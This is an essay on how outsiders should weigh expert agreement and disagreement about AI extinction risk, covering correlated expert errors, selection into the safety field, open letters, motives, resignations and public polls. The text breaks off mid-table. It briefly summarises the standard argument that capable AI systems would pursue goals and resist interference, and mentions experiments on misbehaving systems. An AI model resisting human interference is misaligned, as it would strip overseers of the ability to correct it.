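In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad way to judge it, but argues that the agreement of someone who merely follows an expert can still be worth something. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his point with a weather forecast. Someone who knows no meteorology may still know which forecasters have usually been right. If she trusts one of them about tomorrow, the rest of us have a reason to trust that forecaster a little more.

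Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. He applies it to climate science, where most researchers rely on colleagues for most of what they believe but know whose work is sound. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive. He concludes that a layperson can reasonably accept the majority view on climate change even if most of the majority are following a few colleagues.

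Coady is right that such followers add evidence, but the evidence they add is limited. Suppose half the leaders in some field are right 90% of the time, and the other half are right 50% of the time, no better than chance. An outsider can't tell the two groups apart, but followers can to some extent. Each follower adopts the opinions of 80% of the good leaders and only 40% of the bad ones. The followers judge the leader independently of one another and never look at the evidence for the claim itself.

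| Who accepts the claim | Likelihood ratio | An initial 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leader | 2.3 | 21% |
| The leader and one follower | 3.3 | 27% |
| The leader and two followers | 4.6 | 34% |
| The leader and any number of followers | below 9 | below 50% |

The ratio can't exceed 9, which is the ratio for a leader whom everyone knows to be good (90 ÷ 10). A million followers can show that she is a good leader, but they can't know more about the claim than she does. These followers also pass Goldman's test, because they are more likely to follow a leader when she is right. Coady's example therefore refutes the rule that people who rely entirely on someone else add no evidence, but it is consistent with Goldman's formula.

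Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, suggests telling the cases apart by asking whether you could have predicted the agreement. He imagines a student who cheats on a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have both written another. If the student knows that Chad always copies Beth, Chad's answer is no help. But if Chad might have copied either Anna or Beth, and chose Beth because he thought her more reliable, his choice is some evidence that she is.

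Coady's point helps less with AI than with the climate. Climate scientists can check a colleague's earlier predictions against later temperatures, but no researcher can check anyone's record on predicting human extinction. An AI researcher who defers to Hinton about extinction probably does so because of his work on neural networks, which requires a different skill from predicting extinction. We could also have predicted that most people who go to work for Yudkowsky's institute would share his main conclusion, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

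### Agreement without copying

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people judge it from the way it walks. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. One of the methods has failed, and we have no reason to think it was Dawn's rather than the other, so Barnett thinks the chances are about even. The millions didn't copy anyone, but they all applied the same method correctly, so once we know one of their answers, we know them all.

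Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, similarly argues that ten experts with the same skills and background knowledge who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright thinks experts need different perspectives as well as the freedom to make up their own minds.

He also criticises the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is more reliable when the experts are more independent. Dellsén assumed that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. But less independent experts agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If we instead assume that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses. Independence alone doesn't make a group reliable, since people who answer by tossing coins are also independent.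 Discussion can make a group more accurate. For example, two experts may each be able to rule out half of the alternatives, and reach the right answer only by talking.

### Counting a thousand opinions as five

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much evidence is left when experts' errors overlap. They asked how many fully independent experts would be as accurate as a given number of dependent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for the simplest case:

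effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. For 1,000 signatories with a correlation of 0.2, it gives:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 200.8 ≈ 5

We can think of each expert's error as having two parts, one that all the experts share and one that is personal. Averaging many opinions cancels out the personal parts, since some people guess too high and others too low, but not the shared part. If ten cooks weigh the same flour on a scale that reads 50 grams too high, their average will be about 50 grams too high, and asking another 990 cooks to use that scale won't correct it.

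| Correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If experts' opinions have a correlation of r, any number of experts can count for at most 1 ÷ r independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who state probabilities. If each expert's opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five independent experts have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which raises an initial probability of 10% to 46%. A thousand independent experts would raise it to near certainty, but a thousand experts with a correlation of 0.2 should move an outsider only about as far as five independent ones.

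The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that we are averaging numerical estimates. None of this is quite true of people who sign a letter. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI researchers' errors about extinction, and nobody could without knowing the right answer.

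Studies of other subjects suggest that 0.2 isn't unreasonably high. Broomell and Budescu describe one in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. We shouldn't put these figures straight into the formula, because experts' judgements also agree when everyone is right. Two good thermometers give nearly identical readings all year because both follow the temperature, though their errors may be unrelated.

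*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes, but shows that it doesn't determine how much a majority can be trusted. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 60% of the time. One time in five they all copy a single member, and otherwise they vote independently. Their correlation is 0.2, so the formula makes them equivalent to five independent voters, whose majority would be right 68% of the time. But the majority of this group is right about 92% of the time, because it is almost always right when the members vote independently. A 600 to 400 vote from this group would also be far better evidence than a unanimous one, since the members would almost never all agree unless they were copying.

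Even a modest correlation makes unanimous mistakes much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels whose members' underlying scores are correlated. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 1 in 20 million when they are independent and about 1 in 2,000 when the correlation is 0.2.

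### Shared mistakes on both sides

An outsider can look for shared error in a group by asking what single mistake would make all its members wrong. Many people who warn about AI learned the argument from the same few writers, above all Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Most versions of the argument assume that a very capable system will pursue goals persistently and resist interference. If that assumption is false, hundreds of people are wrong for the same reason, so the number who agree does little to rule out the mistake.

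The sceptics also share sources of error. Machine-learning researchers take similar courses, publish at the same conferences and have often seen models fail at things a child can do. Many also remember earlier waves of excitement about AI that ended in disappointment. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 25 members of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 would count as about four independent experts. When neural networks succeeded a few years later, they all lost the same reason for doubt, the slow pace of AI research.

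Social pressure can also make people agree in public. Selman recalled that warnings had struck researchers as alarmist in 2009, so a young scientist who was worried might reasonably have kept quiet. In a company where hundreds of colleagues have signed a letter, people may now feel pressure to sound worried. Financial interests can also push people's errors in the same direction, whichever side they are on.

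Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, which shows how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. If two restaurants stand side by side, the first two customers might each choose the one on the left on a friend's advice. The third has heard that the other is better, but she trusts two strangers' choices over one tip, so she goes left too. Later customers see an even fuller restaurant and do the same, so a hundred diners may be there because of two recommendations.

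Agreement is the strongest evidence when it comes from people who would be wrong for different reasons. According to the formula, ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 count as nearly seven independent experts, more than the thousand with a correlation of 0.2. If a security engineer, a historian of technology and a machine-learning researcher who dislikes the usual arguments all concluded that people would lose control of AI, their agreement might add more evidence than that of another hundred safety researchers. Similarly, a person who takes the arguments for danger seriously and still concludes that the risk is tiny is better evidence for the sceptics than another researcher who has never thought about it.

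### People who choose a field because of what they believe

Another explanation for safety researchers' agreement is that people who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 computer science students are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field has 30 worried members and 9 unworried ones. About 77% of the field is then worried, compared with 10% of the students, even though nobody has learned anything since choosing a career.

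The safety researchers' departure also changes the group left behind, in which only 70 of 961 students are worried, or about 7%. Someone who compares the two groups might wrongly conclude that studying safety makes people afraid, or that building AI reassures them.

The effect was probably strong in a February 2026 survey of attendees at a small summit for leaders in existential risk work. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let their answers be published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%. By comparison, the median among researchers at large was 10% on AI Impacts' general question, which was about AI alone and had no deadline.

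The lowest answer at the summit was 5%. In the 2024 Expert Survey, about a quarter of AI researchers gave 1% or less, so the absence of such low answers among the attendees is a strong sign of selection. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in a thousand is unlikely to spend a career on it or be invited. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they held similar ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then reported what they agreed on. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much.

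These leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of them said 70% or more. Such a wide spread doesn't rule out a shared error, because the answers could all be three times too high and still differ this much.

The question was also broader than extinction from AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another attributed most of their estimate to the effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. A headline that "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of human extinction" would therefore be wrong.

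The same pattern is stronger among philosophers of religion. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% of the main group of respondents accepted or leaned towards the existence of God. Among the fewer than 50 specialists in philosophy of religion, about 72% did. The specialists may know arguments that their colleagues have missed, but selection would explain the whole difference if believers were about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to take up the subject. That is plausible, because people who think God doesn't exist have less reason to spend their careers on arguments about God.

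An atheist who dismisses philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field should discount AI safety researchers too, since people already worried about AI are more likely to enter theirs. Anyone who tells the public to trust safety researchers because they know the subject best should explain why the public shouldn't trust philosophers of religion for the same reason. One possible answer is that AI researchers can now run experiments on misbehaving systems, and the results might change a specialist's mind.

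Selection also doesn't make a belief false. Doctors who worry about epidemics are more likely to become epidemiologists, and they are right to worry. But selection does mean that an outsider should not treat the high share of worried people in the field as a result of years of research. Surveying people before they enter the field, and again some years later, would show how much of the worry they brought with them.

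### Three open letters

Several open letters have given the public the impression that experts agree. The best known are the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, the *Statement on Superintelligence* that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, and *Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees published in July 2026.

| Letter | What a signer accepts | What a signer may still believe |
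| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | The risk is 1%, and companies should carry on at full speed |
| October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Extinction is unlikely, and the main dangers are to jobs and freedom |
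| July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | Nobody needs to slow down yet |

The 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, comes closest to a direct claim about extinction. The signers agreed that the danger is real enough to deserve priority, which is the fifth part of the usual warning, but the statement contains no probability, date or policy. Its brevity made it easy for people with very different views to sign.

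The 2025 statement calls for much more. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Most of the signers have no special knowledge of AI, so the total is better evidence of public concern than of expert opinion. The text also mentions several dangers besides extinction, and a signer may have had any of them in mind.

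News reports can make a letter sound stronger than it is. Information Age, which covered the employees' letter when it had just over 1,250 signatures, wrote that researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". But in the passage it quotes, the signers say only that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so, which is different from asking for a slowdown. The signers' own comments also varied in how alarmed they were. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks", while Kim Stachenfeld of Google said only that it was important to understand the consequences of technology used on such a scale.

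The employees see unreleased models and internal tests, so their letter deserves attention for what they know as well as for how many of them signed. But colleagues at one company see largely the same tests and talk to each other about them. So it probably matters more that people from several rival companies signed than that over a thousand people did.

None of the letters shows what the people who didn't sign believe. Some never saw the text, and others may have agreed with it but not signed because they disliked a phrase, feared trouble at work or never sign anything. Suppose 20,000 researchers see a letter and 1,000 sign. If half of those who agree with it sign, then 2,000 agree, or 10%. If only one in ten of those who agree sign, then 10,000 agree, or 50%.

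A missing signature is very weak evidence that a particular researcher disagrees with a letter. If a researcher who saw the letter had a 50% chance of agreeing with it, and one in ten of the people who agree would sign while nobody else would, then learning that the researcher didn't sign lowers that chance only to about 47%.

A missing name is more informative when the person certainly knew about the letter and had every opportunity to sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one, probably because they didn't want the ban it called for. That is no reason to think they had stopped believing in the danger, and within a year all three were backing slower AI development. LeCun counts as a sceptic because he has repeatedly said that the risk is small, regardless of which letters he signed.

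## Motives of those who warn and those who doubt

Many people who warn about AI own shares in the companies that build it, and many who play down the danger would lose money if governments acted on the warnings. An outsider who ignored everyone with a stake would have few people left to listen to, so it makes more sense to ask how likely each person would be to say the same thing if it were false.

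A strong motive moves the likelihood ratio of testimony towards 1, as it did for the mechanic who earned a fee on repairs, but doesn't normally move it below 1. A car owner who learned of the fee would be wrong to conclude that the gearbox is sound. People often make this mistake about AI when they treat proof that a warning is self-serving as evidence that there is no danger. A motive also weakens only the part of a case that rests on someone's word, so a company's interests matter much less if it publishes a test that outsiders can repeat.

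### Danger as advertising

In November 2025, some people in Silicon Valley were accusing Amodei of overhyping AI's risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. On this view, warning that AI could end the world makes the product seem powerful and the company seem careful. A commentary in The State of AI argues that Anthropic gave up unusually little by talking about existential risk for five years, because the subject set it apart from its rivals. In response to the accusation, Amodei told CBS News that his concerns are genuine and that people can already verify some of them.

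The warning that AI could cause human extinction can't have started as marketing, though marketing might explain why a company repeats it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making it in the 2000s, when nobody had a product to sell. Companies also have safer ways to advertise a product's power than warning customers that it might kill them.

In October 2026, when Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weak evidence of sincerity, even though it looks costly. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) explains that companies often use the risk section of such filings to prevent shareholder lawsuits. A lawyer would probably include even an unlikely catastrophe, since including it costs little and leaving it out could be expensive. The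 risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said that long lists are common. SpaceX's list took up only 38 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the same filing, Anthropic's founders presented the company as a way to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so the warning was also part of the sales pitch.

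The political risks are more convincing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts. Two days earlier, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had described AI leaders as "a monumental political liability" in Washington.

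The harm Anthropic suffers for its warnings is easy to overstate. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, but the order had nothing to do with extinction. It followed a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* describes. Government agencies also provide less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Talking about extinction probably brings Anthropic some customers and recruits but also some powerful enemies, and nobody outside the company can say which effect is larger.

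### Danger as a way to win favourable rules

The other charge against the companies is regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulators or gets rules that protect it from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

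Sacks has accused Anthropic of this more often than anyone. In October 2025 he said it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in August 2026 he compared a plan for testing models before release to the queue at a driving-licence office. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that collects his remarks, also quotes him calling superintelligence beyond our control a legitimate worry. But he denied that there was evidence for the level of alarm. So he is a sceptic of the "unproven" kind, whose position doesn't require him to show that the danger is zero.

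When Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits at the end of November, Sacks answered that these are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $40 million spends half of its revenue. Fixed costs put small companies at a disadvantage only if the rules apply to them, so the first thing to check in a particular bill is whom it covers.

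Some of the evidence does support Sacks. A Townhall column points out that Amodei's September essay asked the government to help rival companies discuss their pace, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and didn't mention product liability. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost a large company more than a small one. The column adds that two investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund many of the groups that call for regulation. Sacks says that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. If he is right, METR's estimates should get less weight too.

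The belief could also have come before the investment. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't start worrying in order to protect his shares in the company. He may still have become less critical of Anthropic since buying them.

Other evidence does not fit the charge well. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block training, and wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That delay would mainly affect the few companies whose models can do such work, including Anthropic. The company's record in California is ambiguous. According to *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it publicly opposed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later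 endorsed the much weaker SB 53. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals with paperwork should have preferred the stronger bill. Anthropic's choice looks more like that of a company that wants some regulation, but only rules it can comfortably live with.

Sacks himself proposed a test on 13 September, when he told Amodei and Altman that they led the field and needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints the post in full. Eleven weeks later Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks, and Sacks still called Amodei's accompanying plan obvious regulatory capture. In his defence, six weeks is a small part of what he had asked for, and a company can slow down and still want rules that favour it.

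But he had also written that slowing down would be good business, because the companies face lawsuits if their models enable a serious cyberattack, and customers prefer models that behave predictably. If an outsider attributes slowing down to a commercial motive and carrying on to a political one, nothing the companies do can count as evidence that they are sincere.

The charge of regulatory capture is plausible for particular proposals, such as an exemption from antitrust law. It is a much weaker explanation of why people believe in the danger, because many of them would gain nothing from the rules.

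### What the sceptics stand to lose

Sacks, a venture capitalist, and his firm still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI in December 2025, according to KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He was allowed to keep them under what a government-ethics expert called "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that the ethics office had approved the waivers, and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings at a substantial cost to himself. Selling them was a real sacrifice, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe, since he would have had to do it to take the job whether or not AI was dangerous.

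Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both argued against broad slowdowns. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) puts spending on data centres and related equipment at about $450 billion in 2025 and between $700 billion and $870 billion in 2026. A large share of that goes on chips, so few people would lose more from a pause than Huang. If Huang would call a slowdown unnecessary in 90% of cases where AI is safe and 75% of cases where it isn't, his reassurance divides the odds of danger by 1.2, which lowers a 10% probability of danger only to about 8.5%.

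Andreessen, who funds AI start-ups, has claimed that officials in the Biden administration told him AI would be a business for two or three big companies working with the government. If they did, the fear of regulatory capture has some basis. But this is his own account, and his firm would lose out under such a policy.

The interests of academics are harder to measure. Machine-learning professors depend on grants and on students who want to enter the field, and they might lose both if the public came to see the field as dangerous. Researchers who study present harms compete with safety researchers for the attention of journalists and foundations. LeCun has founded a company on the premise that today's language models are the wrong approach, so he profits if people believe these models won't lead to superintelligence. Safety researchers, by contrast, would lose much of their funding if the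 danger turned out to be small. Authors on both sides also have a financial interest in selling their books.

The academics are still worth listening to, and most of them have far less at stake than Nvidia. They are most useful to an outsider when they say something that weakens their own side's case, such as when a safety researcher says that a feared behaviour didn't appear in a test.

### What Coxon gave up

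Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. By that account, he left two months too early to keep any. Some critics say he was there for less than two months, but he would have forfeited the shares either way. He also said he was leaving the industry, which means giving up some of the highest salaries in the world. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but warning that the company is behaving recklessly seems unlikely to raise their value.

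His posts drew more than 170 million views, and his account went from almost no audience to hundreds of thousands of followers within hours. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that he had received a $20,000 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, and that well-known campaigners reposted him within 15 minutes.

A television presenter asked a former Anthropic researcher, who had warned that AI could "kill us all", whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm had tried to book him for an interview the day after he resigned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. If that is right, his answer was misleading. That would be a reason to be careful with what he says about his own campaign, but people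 who believe what they say also hire publicists. The firm's clients have included Yudkowsky and Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction is a diversion.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote the most useful criticism. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but argues that Coxon belonged to a movement worried about AI before he worked at either company. Goertzel has his own interest, since he runs a project to build human-level AI. But if he is right, Coxon was already worried when he took the job, and what he saw inside the companies explains less of his alarm. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, and that he feared what pressure to race would make it do later.

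Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is easier to check than his prediction. The next day, one of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

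Hubinger kept his job, and saying that his team's problem is unsolved makes his team look more important. Still, few companies would want a senior employee to say this publicly a few weeks before a share sale. He gave up less than Coxon, who resigned, but he knew more about the safety work.

Coxon also wrote that many executives choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect more alarm in public than in private. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* quotes his thread at length.

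Some of the people who left earlier risked more than others. Mills notes that researchers from other companies, particularly Google, had resigned over safety, but they did so after years of work and presumably once their shares were safe. Hinton had finished his career when he left. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth well over a million dollars, most of what his family owned. OpenAI dropped the demand after a public outcry, so he kept the shares. He now runs the AI Futures Project and is much better known than he was as an employee. But he couldn't have counted on either outcome when he refused, so the risk he thought he was taking is still evidence of his sincerity.

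### How much a costly warning adds

A warning is better evidence when the speaker loses something by giving it, because people who don't believe it then have little reason to give it. Suppose a company head who profits from warnings would give one in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and 75% of those where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, so the warning raises an initial 10% probability of danger to about 12%. Now suppose an employee would resign and forfeit shares to give the same warning in 10% of the cases where the danger is real and 2% of those where it isn't. The ratio is then 5, and the warning raises the probability from 10% to about 36%.

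As with Hinton's change of mind, that ratio applies only to a person we picked in advance. If 100 employees each decided independently, at least one would almost certainly resign in protest if the danger were real, but there would also be an 87% chance of at least one such resignation if it weren't. The news that somebody resigned therefore has a ratio of only about 1.15. The share of staff who left for this reason, and how it compares with other industries, would be more informative.

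There is also a limit to what any sacrifice can prove. Suppose only people who are truly alarmed would ever give up their shares, so that we can be certain the person is sincere. Then:

likelihood ratio = P(becoming alarmed if the danger is real) ÷ P(becoming alarmed if it isn't)

The size of the sacrifice no longer affects the estimate. If a researcher like Coxon would become alarmed in 60% of the cases where the danger is real and 40% of those where it isn't, the ratio is 1.5, and the initial 10% rises to about 14% whether he gave up $10,000 or $10 million. A ratio of 5 requires a researcher who is five times as likely to become alarmed when the danger is real as when it isn't, and that depends on the researcher's judgement.

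In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October. They were clearly sincere, but they were wrong. Coxon's lost shares are likewise only a reason to think he believes what he says. He knows far more about AI than the farmers knew about the end of the world, and that knowledge is the reason to listen to him about the danger.

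### Doubt made to order

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies responded when research in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer. The companies hired a public-relations firm and paid for research that would make the question seem unsettled. One tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Some people who had worked for the tobacco industry later disputed the evidence on climate change. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, ran a research programme for a tobacco company and then helped found an institute that questioned global warming.

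| Mark of those campaigns | Among those who doubt the AI danger | Among those who warn of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies denied in public what they knew in private | No known documents show this | Coxon reports more fear in private than in public |
| The campaign hid broad scientific agreement | No, because researchers really do disagree | No, though letters can make agreement look broader than it is |
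| Interested parties paid for voices that looked independent | Yes, in political campaigning | Partly, through donors who also hold shares in AI companies |
| The same few experts turned up in unrelated disputes | No | No |
| The aim was to delay regulation | Yes, for some companies and investors | No, most want more of it |

The clearest resemblance is in election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, has spent millions against candidates who tried to regulate AI. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, offered influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* also reports that two investigators connected the organisation to two social media accounts that posed as each other's opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent messages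 while pretending to be someone terrified of AI, so at least a little of the alarm online may have come from people paid to discredit it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the fund's main donors, though OpenAI says it isn't responsible for the fund. In November 2026 he and Altman jointly argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. Someone could support both the fund and such limits by wanting strict rules for superintelligence and few for other AI. But how seriously to take his call for limits depends partly on which candidates the money helps to defeat.

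This campaign is mostly about China and regulation, and makes little attempt to argue that extinction is impossible. The main difference from tobacco is that cigarette companies were hiding a result that independent scientists had already established, whereas nobody has established how likely AI is to end humanity. Many of the best-known doubters are also critics of the industry. Gebru, who thinks present harms matter more, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. (She says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned.) Google is one of the companies that a manufactured campaign would be trying to protect.

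## How the public judges the warnings

Nearly two thirds of Americans think there is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, according to a September 2026 poll by Public First, a London research firm, for Politico. But few American voters name AI among the issues that matter most to them. Most people know no more about the subject than Goldman's outsider does, so their answers are poor evidence of the danger itself but better evidence of which warnings people believe.

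### The Politico poll

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, and more than 2,000 people in each of Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Among the Americans, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

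In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. An average of 12% across the six chose "almost certainly". The average without the United States must be about 11%, so Americans are unusually fatalistic.

"Terrified" is too strong a word for these results. Only 37% of Americans chose an answer stronger than "moderate", and "moderate" may mean a 1% chance of extinction to one person and 30% to another. The answers listed in news reports also include nothing between "moderate" and "very small", so someone who thinks the risk is small but not tiny may have chosen "moderate".

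Supporters of the two main parties disagreed less than they do on most subjects. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought destruction almost certain. The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters, but only 17% of Trump voters, chose the next answer down, a significant risk.

Public First also found that 48% of US respondents thought AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue for the benefits. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%. These figures may overstate how many people want development to stop, because the question seems not to have offered slower development as an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 Americans that same week, in which most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

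### Honest fear or advertising

The poll asked whether people in the AI industry who warn that AI could kill everyone believe what they say. About half of Americans thought the warnings were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing. Reports of the poll differ on whose warnings these were. The Express Tribune refers to AI leaders, while *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report, refers to employees of AI laboratories. The difference matters because a company head has more to gain from alarming marketing than an employee does. Dima adds that people in all six countries were more likely to think the warnings sincere than not, and that Trump voters suspected marketing more often than Harris voters did.

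Trust in AI companies is not why people believe the warnings. When CBS News asked in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities picked gaining power and replacing human workers (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). A company's warning about its own product may be convincing because listeners expect companies to praise what they sell. Believing such warnings is sensible for most products, but less so when a reputation for caution also attracts customers.

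Some people who fear AI don't seem to rely on the industry's word. If 63% see at least a moderate risk and only about half think the warnings are sincere, then at least 13% see a risk but didn't call the warnings sincere. They may have got the idea from politicians, their own experience or films. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when asked about AI. "People relate to that," he said. His own main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

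### How the question changes the answer

Other pollsters have asked Americans about much the same fear and got very different results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* covers a poll of 1,004 registered voters in the spring of 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran a few months later. The most recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

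| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
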